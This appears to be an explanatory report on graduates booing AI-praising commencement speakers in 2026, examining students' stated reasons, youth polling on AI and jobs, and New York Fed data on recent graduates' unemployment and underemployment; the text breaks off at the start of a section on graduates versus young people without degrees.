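# Why graduates booed AI at the 2026 commencements: the job-market fears and the evidence for them

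## What happened when speakers praised AI at the 2026 commencements?

In May 2026, graduating students at several universities in the United States booed commencement speakers who praised artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known case was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who spoke at the University of Arizona on 15 May. Students and reporters mostly attributed the booing to fears about jobs: entry-level jobs were scarce, AI systems kept getting more capable, and the gains seemed likely to go to a few people in technology.

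The speakers mostly meant generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text, code, images or audio on request. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when many of this year's undergraduates were just starting college, according to NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Students who took the usual four years could therefore use it for all but their first few months. By the time the class graduated, technology companies were also promoting AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

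The argument about jobs uses several terms with narrow meanings. An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience in the field. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which publishes statistics on graduates' employment, defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not usually require a degree, so a history graduate working as a barista counts as underemployed, not unemployed. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or people already use it for, and a high score does not mean that the job will disappear.

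### The first weekend

Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property company Tavistock, gave the first of the booed speeches on Friday 8 May at the University of Central Florida, to graduates in the arts, humanities, communication and media. She said that change can be daunting, then told them, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution." 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* reports that there were murmurs, Caulfield paused, and boos erupted. She turned round with her hands out, asked what had happened, said she had "struck a chord" and asked to be allowed to finish. Someone in the audience shouted "AI SUCKS!"

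Caulfield continued, saying that only a few years earlier AI had played no part in people's lives, and the graduates cheered, according to Associated Press reporters Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026) in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*. When she then said that AI capabilities were now "in the palm of our hand", they jeered. The change in their reaction suggests that they were responding to what she said about AI and were not merely restless or bored with her.

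The following afternoon, Scott Borchetta, the founder of Big Machine Records who signed Taylor Swift, spoke at Middle Tennessee State University. The university had renamed its media college after him at the start of the academic year, and many of the graduates in the audience were receiving degrees from it. He said that streaming had changed the economics of the music business, social media had changed how listeners find artists, and "AI is rewriting production as we sit here."

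At that point the boos were scattered, according to the music site Stereogum (which dates the ceremony a day late, to 10 May). They got louder when Borchetta answered, "I know it. Deal with it. Like I said, it's a tool." Over the noise, he told the graduates to do something about it and make the tool work for them. Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* also quotes him saying, "You can hear me now or pay me later." A good part of the booing in Tennessee was therefore a reaction to how Borchetta answered the first boos, rather than a verdict on AI in music.

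The university's own write-up, MTSU News' *MTSU spring ’26 grads urged to ‘give something back … embrace opportunities’* (2026), omits the boos but prints longer passages of the speech, which are gentler than the clips. Borchetta called AI "a much bigger genie" than streaming and said it would not go back in the bottle. But he also told the graduates that nobody could automate their taste, and that they should put their effort into the craft of creation because platforms come and go.

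Marquette University in Milwaukee held its commencement on the same Saturday and awarded degrees to 1,842 undergraduates. The speaker was Chris Duffey, a Marquette alumnus who promotes AI at the software company Adobe and who used AI to "co-author" a book about business innovation. The university announced the choice on 23 February, long before the ceremony, and the campus news outlet Marquette Wire (2026) reported that some students and alumni took it as a "slap in the face". Students petitioned for a different speaker.

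The evidence that anyone booed Duffey on the day is thin. It comes from one graduate, Sami Wargo, who told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she and other students around her booed his message. Marquette University's *Highlights from Marquette’s 2026 Commencement ceremonies* (2026) doesn't mention boos, which proves little, since universities don't publicize booing. But the passages the university chose to print from Duffey's speech don't mention AI either. In them, he compares the present with the age of the printing press and tells the graduates that the world needs ethical leaders. Wargo's account is believable and fits the months of complaint beforehand, but it supports booing only in one part of the arena, not the stadium-wide noise that the Associated Press reporters describe at other campuses.

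On Sunday 10 May, Jensen Huang praised AI to graduates at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Axios, which had been collecting cases of booing, noted no audible pushback. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the world's AI runs on, so he had as large a stake in the subject as any speaker of the season. "No generation has entered the world with more powerful tools," he said, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2026), which conferred more than 5,800 degrees that day. He also said that every industry would change and that graduates should not fear the future.

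On Nvidia's own blog, *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (Leib, 2026) reports that the crowd cheered when Huang said that scientists and engineers have a responsibility to advance AI's capabilities and its safety together. A company's account of its chief executive's speech is weaker evidence than an independent report, but the line is a plausible one to cheer because it is about restraint as much as progress. The audience probably mattered too. Huang was speaking at Carnegie Mellon, which, as he reminded his listeners, is one of the places where AI research began, and its graduates include many of the people who will build these systems. Caulfield spoke to humanities and communication students, and Borchetta to a crowd with many would-be musicians and producers.

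### Schmidt at Arizona

The audience cannot fully explain the reaction, because the loudest case came at a ceremony for an entire university. Schmidt spoke at the University of Arizona's commencement on the evening of Friday 15 May. Reports disagree on the day. SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026), for example, puts the speech on Sunday, but the University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026) confirms that it was on Friday.

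Hollingsworth and Gecker write of an address to about 10,000 graduates, but that is the number of degrees the university conferred, and some people who earn a degree skip the ceremony. According to the university's advance notice, *U of A will confer about 10,000 degrees at Commencement* (2026), more than 30,000 people attend each year, so guests outnumber graduates. Nobody knows how many people in the crowd booed.

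Schmidt began with a short history of personal computing, then moved to AI agents and what students could do with them, at which point the mood turned, according to SiliconANGLE. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Google CEO Relentlessly Booed by Students Over AI Comments at Arizona Commencement* quotes him as saying that graduates could "now assemble a team of AI agents" to help with the parts of a project they could never manage alone. Hollingsworth and Gecker report that the booing grew at a different point, when Schmidt said that AI "will touch every profession, every classroom, every hospital", and every relationship the graduates had. Both accounts link the crowd's reaction to AI, although some of the shouting that evening was about Schmidt himself, whose selection had been controversial.

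Schmidt responded to the interruption differently from Borchetta. "I can hear you," he said, and described the fear he thought he heard, "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating", and that the climate and politics were broken through no fault of the graduates. He said he understood that fear, but NPR reports that graduates booed repeatedly, including at the lines "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will." In his view, the question was whether the graduates would take part in the shaping. He also compared AI to a rocket ship, said anyone offered a seat should get on, and advised the graduates to "find a way to say yes".

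Borchetta's manner made his reception in Tennessee worse, but rudeness doesn't fully explain the booing. Graduates also booed Schmidt, who conceded the point about jobs in nearly the words his critics would have used. He and the other booed speakers all said that AI's arrival was settled and that the graduates' part was to adapt to it or, at best, steer it. Huang said much the same at Carnegie Mellon, so this message doesn't cleanly separate the booed speeches from the rest.

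### The name-reader at Glendale

A few hours before Schmidt's speech, another Arizona audience booed AI for the much simpler reason that it had made mistakes. Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, was using an AI system to read out graduates' names as they crossed the stage. Phoenix New Times reported that the system skipped dozens of graduates and read out the wrong names for others. The ceremony stopped nearly an hour in, and six minutes later the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, told the audience, "We're using a new AI system as our reader." The audience booed loudly.

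Government Technology's *How did AI disrupt a community college graduation ceremony?* reports that Hernandez at first told the affected graduates they could not walk across the stage again, and that the crowd objected to this too. The college later blamed technical issues and apologised.

News stories often list Glendale with the booed speeches, but it should be counted separately. Hernandez was explaining a fault that had just spoiled the day for people in the room, not praising AI or forecasting anything, and families had as much reason to boo as the graduates did. The booing is good evidence that people were irritated with a badly tested product, but poor evidence of what they thought about the job market.

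### What the crowds cheered

Graduates also applauded speakers who talked about AI, as long as the speakers took their side. A week before Caulfield's speech, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak spoke at all three ceremonies of Grand Valley State University in Michigan, which had more than 3,200 graduates in total. "We have AI today – you all have AI: actual intelligence," he said, according to WGVU News' *The Woz at GVSU* (2026). The university's president, Mantella (2026), recalls in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI* that the arena "erupted". She was on stage as his host, so she is not a neutral witness, but Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) also describes applause and cheers.

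The comedian Ronny Chieng went further at Harvard College's Class Day, a celebration for graduating students. He swore at AI repeatedly and told the students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", not to master it. *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reports that he got loud applause. General also notes that Harvard students have plenty of offers from technology firms, so the joke did not depend on an audience with poor prospects.

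Graduates cheered Wozniak for a pun at AI's expense, though people sometimes cite him as proof that they would listen to a technologist on AI. The cheers for him and for Chieng suggest the same disapproval of AI as the boos for Caulfield. Of the well-reported speeches, only Huang's is an exception. He made a plain case for AI, and a large crowd of graduates heard him out.

### How common the booing was

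*College Students 'Boo' Graduation Speeches Mentioning AI* (2026), from the news-comparison site AllSides, had counted at least three booed speeches by 20 May: Caulfield's, Borchetta's and Schmidt's. Duffey's was a fourth if Wargo's account is right. These are a tiny share of all commencements, since the United States has thousands of colleges.

A fairer measure would be the share of speeches promoting AI that drew boos. Press coverage is a poor guide to that share because a booed speech is more likely to make the news, often as a video clip, than one that gets polite applause. Huang's quiet reception got attention mainly because other speakers had fared so badly. Graduates booed on more than one campus but not on all of them, and any more exact estimate would be a guess.

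Caulfield, Borchetta and Duffey spoke within two days of one another, in Florida, Tennessee and Wisconsin, so one crowd had little time to copy another. The graduates at Arizona had a week to see the clips, and some may have arrived ready to join in.

Later speakers had warning too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Stanford University's graduates on 14 June that everyone had been giving him the same advice about what not to say. He joked that people expected this to be hard for him, as "it is the last two letters of my last name". The best advice, he said, was "technology agnostic". According to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai on ‘California optimism’ & doing hard, exciting work* (2026), the rest of his speech covered a road trip to Las Vegas, the Chrome browser's early struggles and the merits of optimism. *Google’s Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford* (Stanciuc, 2026)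 called the speech a "calculated swerve" after what had happened to Schmidt.

Between 100 and 200 of Stanford's 6,000 graduates still walked out on Pichai. The Stanford Daily's *Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout* (2026) reports that they were protesting against Google's work with the Israeli government and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and that students had also walked out of the previous two Stanford commencements. The Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, covers AI services as well as cloud computing, but the protest was not about graduate jobs. Pichai saved the subject of jobs for an interview with the student newspaper, in which he said that AI tools were taking over some of the more repetitive parts of people's work and leaving them to "spend their time in a better way".

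## What reasons did students give, and how many young people share them?

Very few of the students reporters quoted about the booing said they had booed. Others graduated in the same classes but didn't say whether they had joined in. Several were commenting on videos from other colleges, so they could only guess why the graduates there booed.

### Graduates at the booed ceremonies

Sami Wargo, the Marquette graduate who said she booed Chris Duffey, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that AI had become "an increasing threat towards our jobs", which made the choice of speaker seem tone deaf. She had majored in digital media, applied for around 30 jobs and received no offer. Many of the job descriptions she read asked applicants to "collaborate with AI", but she didn't know what that meant, and most of her classes had banned her from using it.

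Ethan Lubin, 22, booed Gloria Caulfield at the University of Central Florida (UCF). He had studied media production and was looking for work as a video editor. The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes his worry that companies use AI "to replace artists rather than work alongside them". He also had an objection unrelated to jobs, that praising AI at a college of arts and humanities "goes against the humanities part".

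Alexander Rose Tyson, who graduated in animation and visualisation, spoke of the UCF crowd as "we". Tyson said people weren't booing from the start, but their emotions took over when the speech became "glazing", slang for excessive praise. Caulfield had already put some of them off by praising rich executives such as Jeff Bezos. Tyson remembered a collective feeling of "This sucks" rather than anyone leading the booing.

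Their fellow UCF graduates disagreed about jobs. Madison Fuentes, who studied creative writing, said students accept that AI exists but struggle with the fact that "it's taking away job opportunities from us", according to News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI*. Modar Kajo, who has a film degree, thought AI could not create a story that nobody has told before, and was "still quite happy about my chances for the foreseeable future". Max Pascual, a fine arts graduate, wrote that people who push generative AI "do not understand that artists find the labour fulfilling".

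Olivia Malone, 22, who was graduating from Arizona and going to law school, called Eric Schmidt's speech disrespectful because students there "are discouraged from using [AI] and penalized for using it". She said the speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's AI model. Hollingsworth and Gecker quote nothing from her about jobs.

Of these seven graduates, three gave the loss of work as a reason: Wargo, Lubin and Fuentes.

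### Comments from other colleges

Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate from the University of Denver, told NPR her gut reaction was that she would have booed too. She worried that AI harms the planet and Black and minority communities, and that it will take graduates' jobs. Kareen Gill, a recent politics graduate of American University, said people her age had found AI exciting when it could write their essays, but didn't want it "messing with our job prospects". She had noticed fewer internships and fewer entry-level jobs like answering phones.

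Penny Oliver, who studied politics at George Mason University, was angry that the advice came from Schmidt. She said in The Verge's *In desperate times, graduates find hope in humiliating tech CEOs* (2026) that graduates had spent tens of thousands of dollars on an education that was supposed to bring them opportunities, and then a man who never has to work again told them to get behind a technology "that's going to replace you". Austin Burkett, a game designer with a new master's degree from New York University, already had a job, but he said some of his former classmates had ended up in short-term gigs training the AI models that were replacing them.

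All four of these outside commenters mentioned jobs, compared with three of the seven graduates from the booed ceremonies. These numbers are much too small to prove a difference, but they are a reason for caution about the jobs explanation, because the people who gave it most consistently weren't there. Some people were also angry without being short of work. Malone was going to law school, Simmons was preparing to become a pediatrician, and Burkett had a job.

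### Objections that were not about jobs

Malone's complaint about penalties was common. Marquette leaves the rules on AI to each professor, and Tyler Hegdahl, a business student there, told Marquette Wire that professors say not to use AI, while the speaker had spent a decade promoting it. The newspaper's executive board argued in a Marquette Wire editorial (2026) that if the ethical use of AI at work mattered so much, the university should have taught it consistently instead of leaving it for a lecture on the last day. In an April 2026 Gallup poll, 42% of college students said their school discourages the use of AI, and another 11% said their school bans it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

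This complaint is about hypocrisy, and a better job market wouldn't resolve it, but it also makes the fear about jobs worse. Wargo, for example, was reading job ads that asked for experience her professors had forbidden her to get.

Some students complained of the opposite. Emkay Manfull, a first-year graphic design student at UCF who had sworn off AI, said teachers and visiting speakers had told students all year that they would fall behind without it. Both complaints can be true on one campus. In an interview for WUWM's *Marquette students are criticizing its choice for a graduation speaker* (2026), Elena Metinidis, the student reporter who covered the dispute, said some Marquette professors forbid AI entirely, some allow it with the right steps and others set no limits. Kiley Brockway, a Marquette senior, was simply tired of hearing about "AI over and over again".

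Malone's other charge, that the speech was an advertisement, also has support from Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies students' attitudes. Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, quotes Das as saying that students hear "a corporate mouthpiece narrative" when technology executives cheer for AI in front of people who are afraid they won't find work. This explanation fits Schmidt and Duffey, but it fits Caulfield and Borchetta less well because neither works for an AI company, and it can't explain Jensen Huang's quiet reception at Carnegie Mellon.

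Students' dislike of being told to accept AI fits more of the cases. The Verge's reporter thought young people particularly hated the message that they must like the technology as well as live with it. Burkett said that the people who call AI "just a tool" are the ones secure enough to do so, and that the phrase puts the blame on the individual. Borchetta had used almost the same phrase in Tennessee, in the reply that made the boos louder.

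Simmons, Gill, Manfull and the Marquette editorial also mentioned the environment, though none of them gave it as their only reason. The editorial contrasted the energy and water use of data centers with the university's sustainability mission.

### The campaign against Schmidt

At Arizona, the boos began when Schmidt took the stage and intensified each time he mentioned AI, according to Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026). So part of the crowd opposed him before he said anything about AI.

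Student groups had been campaigning to have Schmidt replaced. On 28 April they sent out a petition that cited a lawsuit in which Michelle Ritter, a former partner, accuses him of sexual assault. Schmidt's lawyer calls the claims "false and defamatory", and in March a judge sent the case to private arbitration. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the petition had 850 signatures by the week before the ceremony.

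The petition also cited Schmidt's appearance in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and Malone heard people around her yelling "Epstein files!" during the speech. Appearing in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing. The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper, wrote that Schmidt had exchanged emails with Epstein and been invited to dinners and parties, but that it was unclear how many he attended. The Star cites national reports that he declined a dinner in 2013 and that the files show little or no direct interaction between the two men.

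AI was also part of the campaign, but not because of jobs. Audrey Zelinka, who was finishing a master's degree in public health, said at the groups' press conference that they already disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the US military. Students for Justice in Palestine, which organised the Stanford walkout on Sundar Pichai, similarly criticised "rapidly expanding AI", according to *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony* (Bove, 2026).

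The volume of booing at Arizona is therefore weak evidence of how much graduates feared for their jobs. The booing grew louder each time the speaker mentioned AI, which is better evidence that the subject itself bothered them, although a crowd that already disliked him would have been quicker to boo anything he praised.

### How well the interviews support the jobs explanation

Reporters mostly gave jobs as the main reason for the booing, sometimes on very little evidence. The headline of the News 6 story attributes the booing at UCF to "job concerns" and cites "students", but the story quotes only one student, Fuentes. The station also ran an Instagram poll in which 88% of respondents chose "get it out of here", but the respondents were followers who chose to vote, and the poll didn't cover work.

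Marquette is a better test because Metinidis interviewed eight people more than two months before the ceremony, before videos of graduates booing went viral. She told WUWM that worry about entry-level jobs was "a big consensus" among them. She also said that the students had never heard of Duffey and objected to AI, not to him, which avoids the complication at Arizona.

But her article quotes seven students by name, and only two of them in connection with work. Amy Henry said that "so many of our careers are at risk from AI", and Gigi Martin was studying computer science, a field the article describes as threatened. The other five talked about Jesuit values, the classroom rules, the value of a degree or the talented classmates the university had passed over. Two of the seven weren't graduating. Metinidis heard the full conversations, so her summary deserves some weight, but the quotations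 she printed are more varied than it suggests.

The students in these stories aren't typical of graduates either, so their reactions don't show how nursing or engineering graduates felt. The Verge noted that the strongest reactions on video came mainly from liberal arts and humanities students, and most of Caulfield's audience had degrees in creative fields such as film, animation and media production. Generative AI produces the kinds of work these students trained to make, so they have more reason than most graduates to fear for their jobs and to dislike the technology on principle. The Verge also reports that graduates of CalArts, a California art school, booed their president, Ravi Rajan, off the stage. Rajan had cut creative programs and promoted AI through partnerships with technology companies, so objections to AI were again mixed with a local grievance.

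Some of the people booing weren't entering the job market. MTSU Sidelines, the student newspaper at Middle Tennessee State, reported that both soon-to-be graduates and audience members booed, but it didn't quote anyone about their reasons.

Jobs are still the most common reason, appearing in seven of the eleven accounts from after the ceremonies began. They were probably the most important reason at UCF and Marquette, but the evidence that they mattered most is weaker for Arizona. Plausibly, worry about jobs had made AI a sore subject, and the choice of speaker or a line like "Deal with it" then set off the booing. The interviews aren't enough to establish how much each contributed.

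### How many young people expect AI to cost them work

Polls can show how common the fear was, but not why a particular crowd booed. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out before the commencements. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy* (2026), a Harris Poll survey, came out afterward. In the table, Gen Z means adults born between 1997 and 2008.

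| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Young people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Institute of Politics | 3–7 November 2025; 2,040 people aged 18–29 | Is AI a threat to your job prospects? | 59% yes |
| Harvard Institute of Politics | Same | Will AI create more opportunities for you, or take more away? | 44% take away, 14% create, 17% no change, 23% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Will advances in AI mean more or fewer job opportunities for people? | Gen Z: 81% fewer, 4% more, 12% not much difference |
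| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | Under 30: 73% fewer |
| Just Capital | 24–28 August 2026; 1,007 people aged 18–25 | Are you concerned that AI will make it harder to get an entry-level job in your field? | 47% of recent graduates concerned |

Young adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. Between 73% and 81% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer than half expect it to take opportunities from them or are concerned about their own first job. The Just Capital survey found the same split on a broader question, with 42% of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good for the country and 42% expecting it to do more good than harm for themselves. Kajo, the film graduate who thought his own chances were fine, is therefore less unusual than his classmates'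 views suggest.

Quinnipiac's pollsters noticed this pattern among workers of all ages. While 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities for people, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The lower figure is less reassuring for graduates, who often don't have a job.

Harvard's 59% combines the 26% of young people who called AI a major threat to their prospects in late 2025 with the 33% who called it a minor one, according to Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects*. Another 23% saw no threat. Hollingsworth and Gecker cite a higher figure from Harvard's 2025 polling, about 70%, but it covers only college students. College graduates were also somewhat more likely to expect to lose opportunities (49%) than people without a degree who weren't in college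 (42%).

It is less clear whether young people are more worried than their elders. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting fewer opportunities fell steadily with age, from 81% of Gen Z to 57% of people born before 1946. Pew found almost no difference among adults under 65, with 73% of those under 30, 74% of those aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expecting fewer jobs. Pew's question covered the next 20 years and Quinnipiac's gave no period, which may explain part of the gap, because a 60-year-old can expect fewer jobs within 20 years without expecting fewer soon. Quinnipiac's Gen Z figure also comes from a fraction of its 1,397 respondents, so its margin of error is wider than the 3.3 points for the whole sample.

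Pew's surveys show that adults under 30 have become more worried about AI. The share who expect it to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first time it was a majority. The commencement videos may have contributed to the latest rise, since they had been circulating for weeks when Pew did its interviews, but most of the increase since 2021 came before them.

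Some pollsters asked about harm that had already happened. In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 between 29 July and 4 August, found that 27% believed an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. These figures measure what people believe happened. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down, and many people can report the same acquaintance's layoff. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm Generation Lab ran the Axios poll, suggested that AI is an easy "faceless thing" to blame when people are unhappy about nearly everything.

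Dislike of AI extends well beyond graduates. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month as the booing, in which more than 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Relatives in the audience may therefore have been ready to join the booing.

### Why young people use AI and resent it

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 51% of Americans aged 14 to 29 use generative AI at least weekly, 22% of them daily. Yet only 22% said it makes them excited, down from 36% a year earlier, while the share who said it makes them angry rose from 22% to 31%. The share who felt anxious was about the same as before, at 42%. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people in late February and early March, and about 44% of them were students aged 14 to 18, according to Education Week (2026), so the figures describe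 young people in general rather than new graduates.

Gallup asked respondents how they felt about AI, but not why. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggested the anger may come from AI hurting the job prospects of entry-level workers. That is plausible, and 48% of employed respondents said that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. But the survey gives as much support to the worry that AI harms learning and thinking. Eight in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that relying on AI to work faster will make learning harder in future, and 42% expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully.

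The heaviest users and the angriest people are mostly different people, which explains part of the apparent contradiction. Among those who never use AI, 59% said it makes them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Non-users made up 19% of the sample, so these figures imply that they account for more than a third of angry respondents, while daily users account for about one in eight. Daily users became less excited and less hopeful over the year, but not measurably angrier.

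That still leaves about half of the angry respondents, who use AI anywhere from weekly to every few months. Das offers an explanation for why they use it. The college students she studied feared that AI would stunt their critical thinking, but many used it anyway because "the cost of not using it felt higher to them". If classmates use AI to finish assignments faster, a student who abstains falls behind. Students might all prefer a college where nobody used AI, but none of them can bring that about by stopping alone. In a Lumina Foundation-Gallup study that Rogelberg cites, 57% of US college students used AI for coursework every week.

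Most students had at some point avoided AI over moral, privacy or accuracy concerns, according to a SurveyMonkey survey for CNBC (2026), and nearly two-thirds said AI had made higher education less worthwhile. That view matches Oliver's anger about tens of thousands of dollars in costs, and students can hold it without thinking that AI works badly.

The fear for jobs makes most sense for people who think AI works well. In the Harvard poll, 63% of college students trusted AI with school or work tasks, although only 18% of young people overall trusted it for mental health support. A student who has seen a chatbot write a passable essay can easily imagine an employer using one for a junior employee's first draft. People can also be comfortable with AI and still worry about finding work. In the Axios poll, 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier,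 and 78% said that finding a job would be somewhat or very difficult.

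## How hard was it for the class of 2026 to find work?

Finding work was harder for new graduates in 2026 than for most classes since 1990, though the great majority of recent graduates who wanted a job had one. Employers were hiring few people, which matters most to someone who has never had a job, but they were not laying off unusual numbers.

### The New York Fed's figures

In the last quarter of 2025, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers, and 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed. News reports in May relied heavily on these numbers, and Axios cited them in its story about the booing. The New York Fed calculates the graduate figures from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households.

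The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* gives the same unemployment rate for the first quarter of 2026, 5.7%, and a slightly lower underemployment rate, 41.5%. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the bank's update, gives figures for the third quarter, the latest available. Unemployment had fallen to 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, but underemployment was back at 42.5%.

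The underemployment rate covers only graduates with jobs, as Poleg points out in *Recent Graduate Underemployment*, so adding it to the unemployment rate gives too high a total. The headline of Lichtenberg's *42% of America's recent college grads* (2026) similarly misapplies the percentage to all recent graduates.

Of every 100 graduates in the labour force at the end of 2025, about 6 had no job, about 40 (42.5% of those employed) were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, and about 54 were in jobs that do. The split was almost the same in the later quarters.

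| Quarter | Unemployment rate | Underemployment rate | Of 100 graduates in the labour force: no job | Job that needs no degree | Job that needs a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 5.7% | 42.5% | 6 | 40 | 54 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% | 6 | 39 | 55 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% | 5 | 40 | 55 |

A graduate was therefore about seven times as likely to have a job that didn't require a degree as to have no job. The New York Fed cautions that such jobs aren't always unskilled or badly paid, and that some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on. Even so, someone who paid for four years of college to become an animator and now works in a shop has reason to feel the job market has failed them.

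The figures that reporters quoted in May showed little about the class of 2026, because most of its members were still students and the New York Fed leaves out people enrolled in school, as Poleg notes in *Graduate unemployment*. The figures described earlier classes, but they were still relevant, since students could see how their older friends were doing. The third quarter was the first full quarter with the new graduates in the job market, and unemployment fell during it.

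That fall is only weak evidence that the class did well, because the series covers everyone aged 22 to 27 and one class is a small part of that group. The figures also understate the difficulty because they leave out graduates who start a master's degree after failing to find a job, just as they would leave out Olivia Malone, the Arizona graduate who was going to law school anyway.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that this year's graduates might face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years". Recent graduates' unemployment is always high in summer, but in 2026 it was not significantly higher than in earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of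 older graduates or young people without degrees.

They then added people who said they wanted a job but aren't counted as unemployed in the official rate. This raised recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, so the usual figure leaves out a fair number of discouraged people. But the broader rate didn't jump significantly in 2026 either. A household survey reaches only so many new graduates in three months, so a modest increase could go undetected, but one as large as some people predicted would have been hard to miss.

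A fuller account of the class will take longer, because colleges usually wait until about six months after graduation to ask graduates what they are doing, and national results for a May class tend to appear the following year.

### Was it the worst market in a dozen years?

One common claim was that graduate unemployment had reached its highest level in a dozen years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Unemployment among young college graduates outpaces overall U.S. joblessness rate* (2025) included the qualification "excluding during the coronavirus pandemic", without which the claim is badly wrong. Graduate unemployment reached 13.3% in June 2020, according to New York Fed data reported in *The unemployment rate of fresh US graduates climbed to an all-time high* (2020) by SMM, a metals-market news service. That was more than twice the rate in early 2026.

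WKBW's *Class of 2026 faces tough job market and AI concerns* makes a more cautious claim, that the 5.7% unemployment rate at the end of 2025 was a four-year high. Even that was out of date by the autumn of 2026, when the rate was at its lowest in more than a year.

Graduates in early 2026 were a little more likely to be unemployed than graduates at the worst point of the early 1990s or early 2000s, even though there had been no recession. They were still much better off than the classes that followed the financial crisis. SMM lists the previous peaks in graduate unemployment as 5.1% in November 1992, 5.3% in February 2002 and 7.9% in December 2010.

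The rate was also well above its level shortly before the pandemic, having risen from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to a media advisory from the New York Fed (2026). The bank publishes three-month averages and revises recent ones, so a difference of a tenth of a point from the quarterly figure means little. Two more people in every hundred without work is a real deterioration, but *The job market for recent college graduates* (Conversable Economist, 2026) understandably describes students' fear as exaggerated and finds no "job apocalypse" in the data.

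### Do graduates almost never have higher unemployment than other workers?

By the time the class of 2026 graduated, the unemployment rate for graduates had been above the national rate for years. Axios wrote that this "almost never happens", which was true for most of the period from 1990 to 2018 but was out of date by 2026.

Bloomberg reported in 2022 that graduates' unemployment rate had been above the national rate in every month since the start of 2021, and that their old advantage had reversed in mid-2018. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, smooths the data over 12 months and dates the reversal to February 2019. On his measure, graduates have had higher unemployment than the average worker in every month since. The earlier pattern, which Axios treated as normal, had therefore ended before students who entered college in 2022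 began their degrees.

In June 2022, the unemployment rate was 4.1% for graduates and 3.5% for all workers, a gap of 0.6 points. By early 2026 the gap had grown to 1.4 points, which Olson found to be the widest on record. In mid-2010, graduates' unemployment was below the national rate, at around 7% compared with close to 10%. The recession had hit construction and manufacturing first, and those industries employ many people without degrees.

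The gap probably narrowed later in 2026. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, according to NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026). If it stayed near that level, the rate for graduates was about one percentage point higher than the national rate in the third quarter.

Some of the gap reflects age. "All workers" in this series means everyone from 16 to 65, and most of them have years of experience that a 22-year-old lacks. For decades a degree more than made up for this disadvantage, but it no longer does. That change began before the pandemic and well before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, though it may have added to it since.

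### Graduates and young people without degrees

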